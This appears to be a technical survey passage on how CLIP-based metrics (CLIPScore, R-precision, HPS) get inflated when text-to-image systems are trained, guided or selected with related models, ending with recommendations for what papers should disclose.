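Classifier-free guidance is still a standard baseline. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026) compares new methods with a constant scale of 7.5, and reports the CLIP score and metrics trained to predict which images people prefer. The guidance doesn't follow the gradient of any of these metrics, but researchers can still inflate the scores through their choice of scale.

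*Guidance Matters* (2026) shows this with Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. As the guidance scale rose from 5.5 to 20, CLIPScore and several human-preference metrics generally increased, even though strong guidance caused oversaturated colors and visible artifacts. For one picture of an astronaut on a horse, the preference metric HPS v2 rose from 31.45 to 32.60 over that range.

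This matters for newer guidance methods, because many of them strengthen the prompt's effect without openly raising the scale. *Guidance Matters* estimates a method's effective scale from how far its prediction $\hat\epsilon^*$ moves in the usual guidance direction, $\Delta\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)$:

$$s_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big\|\text{proj}_{\Delta\epsilon}\big(\hat\epsilon^*-\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big)\big\|}{\|\Delta\epsilon\|}$$

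The numerator includes only the part of the movement along $\Delta\epsilon$. Averaging this value over all denoising steps lets us compare the new method with ordinary classifier-free guidance at the same strength.

To show how misleading the usual comparison can be, the researchers invented a method that randomly blanks out words in the prompt to create a weaker prediction, then guides away from it. On 3,200 prompts, its images beat those from ordinary guidance at scale 5.5 67 percent of the time by HPS v2 and 55 percent by CLIPScore. But its effective scale was 8.31, and against ordinary guidance at that scale it won only 47 percent of the time by either metric.

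These win rates come from automated metrics, so they don't show how much worse the strongly guided images looked to people. Some of the rise in CLIPScore is probably real, because stronger guidance makes images follow their prompts more closely, at least up to a point. But the researchers needed no gradient from CLIP to produce the invented method's apparent advantage, and it disappeared once they matched the guidance strength.

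## CLIPScore as a reported result for systems that optimized CLIP

Researchers often report CLIPScore, or the plain CLIP score that it rescales, as evidence that a text-to-image system follows its prompts. The score is a coarse measure even when nobody has tried to raise it. For systems that used CLIP in training, guidance or selection, it is also inflated, because those steps favor images that CLIP scores too highly.

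A more discerning scorer would help with the coarseness. It would help with the inflation only if its errors differed from CLIP's.

### How often CLIP agrees with the user

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, collected choices that people had made while using Stable Diffusion on a public chat server. A user typed a prompt, a bot returned several images, and the user sent back the one they wanted refined. The collection has 98,807 images for 25,205 prompts, and most prompts have four images. Wu and colleagues used 5,000 of the choices to test how often different scorers ranked the user's image first:

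| Scorer | Picked the user's image |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 26.1% |
| Aesthetic scorer that doesn't receive the prompt | 31.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 32.9% |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 33.1% |
| Human participants | 42.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on other users' choices | 43.5% |

CLIP beat guessing by about 7 points, with a standard error of 0.7, so it clearly detects something users care about. But the human participants beat guessing by 16 points.

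The low human figure also shows how hard the task was. All the candidates for a prompt came from the same generator, so they often matched the prompt about equally well, and the choice then depended on taste. The aesthetic scorer came within 2 points of CLIP without receiving the prompt. CLIP's 33 percent is therefore better evidence of how well its scores match human taste than of whether it can tell a picture of a cat from one of a dog.

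The fine-tuned model in the last row produces the Human Preference Score (HPS), which is 100 times the cosine between its image and text vectors. The training and test choices came from the same online community. That may be why the model outdid the human participants, who had to guess a stranger's taste.

Wu and colleagues also tested the scorers on 398 image pairs, each with one image from DALL-E 2 and one from Stable Diffusion for the same prompt. People agreed with each other on the better image 63.5 percent of the time, while HPS agreed with people 61.5 percent of the time and CLIP 56.8 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so CLIP was again about half as far above chance as people were.

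CLIP recognizes the broad content of artworks better than their style. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to match 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington with short written summaries. Depending on the CLIP model, the right match came first for 66 to 83 percent of the works and was among the top ten for 97 to 99 percent. The best model for identifying artistic style was right only 46 percent of the time, although many of its mistakes were between neighboring styles such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism. They also found that CLIP was poor at detecting visual defects in AI-generated paintings.

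In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad mixed pictures with random noise and found that CLIP gave the noisier versions higher scores, up to a noise share of about 45 percent. (The printed formula swaps the shares of picture and noise, but that doesn't fit the description of the result.) Nobody had optimized those pictures against CLIP, so the higher scores reflect a flaw in CLIP itself.

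### AttnGAN used one model for training and grading

Grading a generator with the model that trained it is older than CLIP. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *AttnGAN*, first trained an image-text matching model, called DAMSM, on real pictures and captions. They then added its loss to the usual GAN loss when they trained their generator:

$$L=L_G+\lambda L_{\text{DAMSM}}$$

A higher $\lambda$ pushes the generator harder towards images that DAMSM matches with their captions. Xu and colleagues used DAMSM's encoders again to measure the result with R-precision.

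R-precision comes from document retrieval. If a query has $R$ relevant documents and $r$ of them appear among the top $R$ results, the R-precision is $r/R$. Xu and colleagues adapted it into the caption test later used for FuseDream, which ranks an image's own caption against 99 others, so guessing would give 1 percent. They averaged the result over 30,000 images.

On the CUB bird photographs, the weight of the loss had a much larger effect on R-precision than on the Inception Score:

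| Weight $\lambda$ | Inception Score | R-precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.19 | 16.55% |
| 1 | 4.35 | 34.96% |
| 5 | 4.35 | 58.65% |
| 10 | 4.29 | 63.87% |

Xu and colleagues took the rise in R-precision as evidence that the images fitted their captions better. Better fit probably explains part of the rise, because the loss gave the generator detailed information about the words in each caption. But R-precision would also have risen if the generator had only learned to exploit DAMSM's errors, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

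As a safeguard, they raised the weight $\lambda$ only until the Inception Score began to fall on held-out data, which gave 5 for the birds. Choosing by R-precision alone would have given 10.

### Generated images that outscored photographs

Two years later, Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019), in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, computed R-precision for real MS-COCO photographs as well as for generated images. The photographs came last. Hinz and colleagues also introduced a metric called Semantic Object Accuracy, or SOA, which uses an object detector. For each of 80 kinds of object, they generated images from captions that mention it and counted how often the detector found it:

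$$\text{SOA-C}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{i\in I_c}D(i,c)$$

$C$ is the set of object classes, $I_c$ the images that should contain class $c$, and $D(i,c)$ is 1 if the detector finds that class in image $i$ and 0 otherwise. These are some of the results:

| Images | R-precision | SOA-C | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 68.58% | 74.97% | 6.09 |
| AttnGAN | 83.80% | 25.88% | 33.10 |
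| DM-GAN | 91.87% | 33.44% | 27.34 |
| OP-GAN, their own system | 89.01% | 35.85% | 24.70 |
| OP-GAN, given no object boxes | 72.71% | 16.55% | 45.79 |

The version in the last row scored higher than real photographs on R-precision, even though it had the worst FID in the comparison and the detector found the requested object in only a sixth of its images on average.

The shared matching model probably does not explain the whole reversal. Hinz and colleagues also had a captioning program describe each image and compared its description with the original caption. On this test DM-GAN scored 0.823 and the photographs 0.795. A photograph contains many things its caption leaves out, while a generated image may contain little beyond what the caption mentions, which could make the generated image easier to match. But AttnGAN scored only 0.695 on the captioning test and still beat the photographs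 by 15 points on R-precision, so the overlap between its loss and the metric probably accounts for a good part of that lead.

R-precision also has a weakness that doesn't depend on training. Hinz and colleagues give the example of the caption "a person stands on a snowy hill". If none of the 99 random captions mentions snow, a plain white image may be enough to rank the right caption first.

A larger pool of captions makes the test harder. Suppose an image's own caption outscores a random caption with probability $q$. If the comparisons are independent, it ranks first among $K$ candidates with probability

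$$q^{K-1}$$

With $q=0.9999$, that is 99 percent for 100 candidates and 5 percent for 30,000. *Realistic Image Generation using Region-phrase Attention* (2019) reports a similar drop. AttnGAN scored 85.47 percent on "R-precision(100)" and 6.7 percent on "R-precision(30K)", where the labels presumably give the number of candidates. The paper's new method scored 86.44 and 9.5 percent. The two methods were almost tied on the small pool, but the new one found the right caption about 40 percent more often on the large pool.

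### CLIP replaces the older matching models

Researchers later kept the R-Precision retrieval test but used CLIP to rank the captions. *Automatic Scene Generation* (2024), a survey, lists this version as a separate metric, CLIP R-Precision. The change removed the overlap between the model a system optimizes and the model that scores it for systems such as AttnGAN and DM-GAN, but created the same overlap for systems that train on CLIP or search with it.

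*StyleT2I* (2022) used CLIP R-precision to compare methods that generate faces and birds from descriptions. One of them, TediGAN-B, uses CLIP to adjust a GAN's latent code separately for each text, so it was scored on a metric close to its own objective. The two differ somewhat because the scoring encoder was a CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole dataset, including the test captions and images. *StyleT2I* justifies this choice by saying that the fine-tuned model agrees better with people's ratings. That agreement was presumably measured on ordinary generated images, and it may not hold for images optimized against CLIP.

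*Attribute-Centric Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) used a similar fine-tuned scorer and warned that model-based metrics "cannot be fully equated with human perception". Both studies therefore also asked 12 people to rank the images by quality and by how well they matched the text.

The overlap between training and evaluation is closer in *GALIP* (2023), a GAN that uses CLIP's ViT-B/32 model in both its generator and its discriminator. *GALIP* measures text match with CLIPSIM, another name for the average CLIP score. A high CLIPSIM could mean that the design works well or that the generator has learned to exploit CLIP's features. FID, the other metric reported, can't distinguish these two cases because it ignores the text.

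### A change of two brightness steps

Ganz and Elad measured how small a change to an image can make the CLIP score rank images wrongly. They scored three kinds of images against a text: photographs that the program Imagic had edited to match the text, the unedited photographs, and pure noise. For scoring, they used ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that researchers commonly use for this purpose. They then attacked the images by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255, or two brightness steps, to lower the scores of Imagic's edits and raise the others.

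Ganz and Elad repeated the test with CLIP-JEM, their successor to the adversarially trained CLIPAG. During training, they also used the model's gradients to turn random pixels into images, then trained the model to give those images low scores.

| Images | CLIP | CLIP after attack | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic's edits | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
| Unedited photographs | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
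| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

Without an attack, CLIP ranked the images correctly. After the attack, the unedited photographs scored 0.05 higher than even the edits that had not been attacked. The noise scored only 0.0006 higher than those edits, which is effectively a tie.

The size of the score increase matters more than the change in ranking. Imagic's edits raised the CLIP score by 0.029 over the unedited photographs. A barely visible pattern raised it by 0.081, almost three times as much, without making any of the requested changes.

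CLIP-JEM still ranked the edited and unedited pictures correctly under attack, although the margin between them shrank from 0.0205 to 0.0085. Its training included attacks on pixel values, so the result doesn't show how well it would resist other manipulations, such as adding written words to a picture.

The attack in this test could also change every pixel separately, which most text-to-image systems can't do. The 0.081 is therefore a rough guide to how much the score can be inflated, and the inflation in a typical published result should be smaller.

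### Scoring with a different CLIP model

The easiest precaution is to compute the reported score with a CLIP model that the system did not use to generate or rerank the images. This works less well the more errors the two models share.

Suppose the guiding encoder's score is $S_1=M+U+E_1$ and the scoring encoder's is $S_2=M+U+E_2$. Here $M$ is the true match, $U$ is an error that both models make, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are errors peculiar to each. Let all four be independent and normally distributed. If a system selects images that are on average $k$ standard deviations above the mean on $S_1$, the true match rises by

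$$k\,\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_U^2+\sigma_{E_1}^2}}$$

and the other parts of $S_1$ rise in proportion to their own variances. Take variances of 1 for the match, 1 for the shared error and 2 for the guiding encoder's own error, with $k=2$. The guiding encoder then reports a gain of 4, a second CLIP model reports 2, and a scorer that shares no errors with CLIP reports 1, which is the true improvement. The numbers are invented, but they show why a second CLIP model can remove much of the inflation and still give a misleading result.

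Most of the gain in Ganz and Elad's unaugmented drawings disappeared when the drawings were scored with other CLIP models, but GLIDE's score was still inflated when measured with a separate encoder.

Ganz and Elad trained several versions of CLIP-JEM and used each to make pictures directly, with 50 gradient steps on the pixels. One version uses the ViT-B/32 architecture, and the others use ConvNext. They used ViT-B/32 to score the pictures made for MS-COCO captions. They also ran T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that grades different skills with different models. In the table, CLIPSIM is the average CLIP score multiplied by 100.

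| Guiding encoder | FID | CLIPSIM | Non-spatial relations, graded by CLIP | Color, graded by B-VQA | Spatial relations, graded by UniDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 0.334 | 0.531 | 0.026 |
| ConvNext base | 34.8 | 31.6 | 0.315 | 0.580 | 0.071 |
| ConvNext large | 26.7 | 31.7 | 0.315 | 0.572 | 0.077 |
| ConvNext XXL | 23.4 | 33.5 | 0.321 | 0.567 | 0.084 |

The ViT-B/32 version had the highest CLIPSIM in the study, just ahead of NÜWA, a large generator with an FID of 12.9. On T2I-CompBench, it scored highest of the versions on the skill measured with CLIP, which resembles its guiding encoder. It scored lowest on color, measured by visual question answering (B-VQA), and on spatial relations, measured with the object detector UniDet.

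The evidence is only suggestive. The guiding encoders differ in design as well as in how closely they resemble the scorer, and the ViT version slightly outscored two of the others on a test of shape, also graded with B-VQA. Still, a reader who saw only the CLIPSIM column would have chosen the version with by far the worst FID.

Rescoring altered copies of an image with the same encoder, as AugCLIP does, can reveal fragile patterns, but not errors that survive the alterations, such as legible words.

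### Scorers from other model families

A scorer unrelated to CLIP can reveal an inflated CLIPScore, as the older retrieval model did for Big Sleep. SOA, which uses an object detector, is an even more specific test. Hinz and colleagues found that SOA ranked the systems in their user study in the same order as people did, and that it correctly scored real photographs far above the images from every generator.

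SOA checks only whether an object is present, so a picture of a person standing next to a pizza would pass for the caption "a person is eating a pizza". It also covers only the 80 object categories its detector was trained on. The question-answering and detection models in T2I-CompBench also check color and position, but each makes errors of its own.

A scorer's independence also depends on whether developers optimized the system against it. DAMSM was a poor check on AttnGAN, which was trained with it, but would have been a reasonable independent check on a CLIP-guided system. If developers start training generators against an object detector, its scores for those generators will be suspect for the same reason.

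Some preference scorers are themselves versions of CLIP. HPS, for example, is a CLIP ViT-L/14 model with the last layers of its image and text encoders retrained on people's choices, using a new training objective. It may well have kept some of the original model's errors. Wu and colleagues also observed that HPS gives more weight than CLIP to how an image looks and less to whether its contents match the text, so a higher HPS can mean that an image looks better but still has the same mistakes.

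### Human judges

Wu and colleagues used human raters as well as HPS to judge a system they had tuned with HPS. They used the score to label generated images as preferred or not, then retrained part of Stable Diffusion so that it could avoid low-scoring images. For each of 100 prompts, they generated one image from the original model and one from the retrained model, using the same random start, and asked five people which image better satisfied the prompt writer's intention. The majority chose the retrained model's image for 72 prompts.

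This is much stronger evidence than a higher HPS would have been, because the retrained model could not exploit these voters' errors. The study is small, but a 72 to 28 result would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good.

Single votes are unreliable, as the 63.5 percent agreement between people shows. If every pair of images had a better one, and each voter picked it independently with the same probability $p$, two voters would agree with probability

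$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Setting this to 0.635 gives $p=0.76$, so a majority of five such voters would pick the better image about 91 percent of the time. Real pairs vary, and some are too close to have a right answer, but the calculation suggests that a few votes per pair can make up for much of the disagreement.

The wording of the question put to human raters also matters. People asked which image they prefer will favor the more attractive one, and even votes on caption match depend partly on appearance, as GLIDE's blurred images showed. Appearance would have less influence on answers to a specific question, such as whether the picture contains two blue spheres.

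### When the score is still informative

The CLIP score is most useful for detecting large differences between systems that did not use CLIP. CLIP ranked the unattacked pictures in the Imagic test correctly, and its results on the National Gallery summaries show that it can usually match a picture to the right description among many. If a new system averages 0.20 on ordinary captions while competing systems average 0.30 with the same scoring encoder, something is probably wrong with the new system.

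Small differences in CLIPScore are hard to interpret, even for systems that didn't optimize CLIP. A gain of 0.005 could come from a better match between image and prompt, a more typical style, or stronger guidance. Averaging over 30,000 images makes such a gain statistically reliable but not more meaningful, because averaging doesn't remove systematic errors in CLIP.

For systems that optimized CLIP, CLIPScore can still show whether the optimization worked. If a run fails to raise the score, there is a problem with its search or its generator. A low score despite optimization probably means the system did not find an image that matches the prompt well, but a high score needs support from evidence other than CLIP.

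### Reporting in 2026

CLIP scores remain a standard part of the results table. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* trains a small network to choose the strength of classifier-free guidance at each step, and reports the CLIP score beside FID, an aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore. HPSv2 is a later version of HPS, and PickScore is another score meant to reflect people's preferences. These are the main results for the smaller of the two generators in the study, on MS-COCO captions:

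| Guidance | FID | CLIP score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.65 | 0.2742 | 0.2547 | 0.1997 |
| Constant | 29.73 | 0.3044 | 0.2817 | 0.2186 |
| Learned schedule | 31.31 | 0.3048 | 0.2829 | 0.2186 |

In this system, the guidance network takes CLIP text vectors as input, and the training loss includes a CLIP reward. The researchers also used the CLIP score on 3,000 images to choose the best checkpoint (a saved version of the network), then reported the CLIP score as a result. They don't name the CLIP models used for the reward and the reported score, so a reader can't tell whether they were the same.

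In this case the reward seems to have had very little effect. Removing it lowered the CLIP score only from 0.3048 to 0.3047, and in another test, making it ten times as strong made no visible difference. One likely reason is that CLIP's gradient could change only the guidance strength, a single number per step, which left almost no room for an adversarial texture.

The paper attributes the learned schedule's higher FID partly to optimizing the CLIP reward. Its own test doesn't support this, because FID was still 31.11 without the reward.

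Guidance strength is a more serious concern. Raising it from 7.5 to 15 in a baseline that applies guidance only during the middle of the process increased the CLIP score from 0.3018 to 0.3029 and HPSv2 from 0.2795 to 0.2815. The learned schedule's lead over constant guidance is smaller on both metrics, at 0.0004 in CLIP score and 0.0012 in HPSv2. A comparison at equal effective strength, as *Guidance Matters* recommends, would show whether the schedule itself helped. The study has no human ratings that could settle the question.

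Reporting several extra metrics is less reassuring than it seems. They all rose when guidance was turned on and hardly changed when the learned schedule replaced constant guidance. The original HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP model, and if HPSv2 and PickScore were also built from CLIP, they agree with the CLIP score partly because they share a base model. Readers can't see this in a results table unless it names each scorer's base model.

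### What a report should disclose

Most importantly, a report of CLIPScore should list every use of CLIP in developing and running the system, including the training loss, any discriminator that uses CLIP's features, guidance, reranking, checkpoint selection and the tuning of settings such as the guidance scale. It should also disclose a CLIP text encoder that only encodes the prompt, although this is less concerning. For each use, the report should name the exact CLIP model and its training data.

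The report should also state how the score was scaled, since the same result can appear as 0.30, 30 or 0.75. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* cites Hessel and colleagues for its CLIP score, which they define as the cosine multiplied by 2.5, but its values near 0.30 are evidently plain cosines. For R-precision, the report should give the number of candidate captions and how they were chosen. For both metrics, the score of real photographs with the same captions is a useful reference, and if a system scores higher than the photographs, its images should be examined more closely.

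A report should also state how many candidates the system generated for each image it scored, which scorer picked the winner, and whether the competing systems were given the same selection step. It should give the guidance scale for every system and, if the scales differ, include a comparison at matched guidance strength.

A paper on a system that optimized CLIP should also report scores from a model outside the CLIP family and people's votes on randomly chosen outputs, along with the question they were asked, the number of voters and how much they agreed. Publishing the highest-scoring images too would take little work, and those images are the most likely to contain any adversarial textures or written prompt words that the optimization found.
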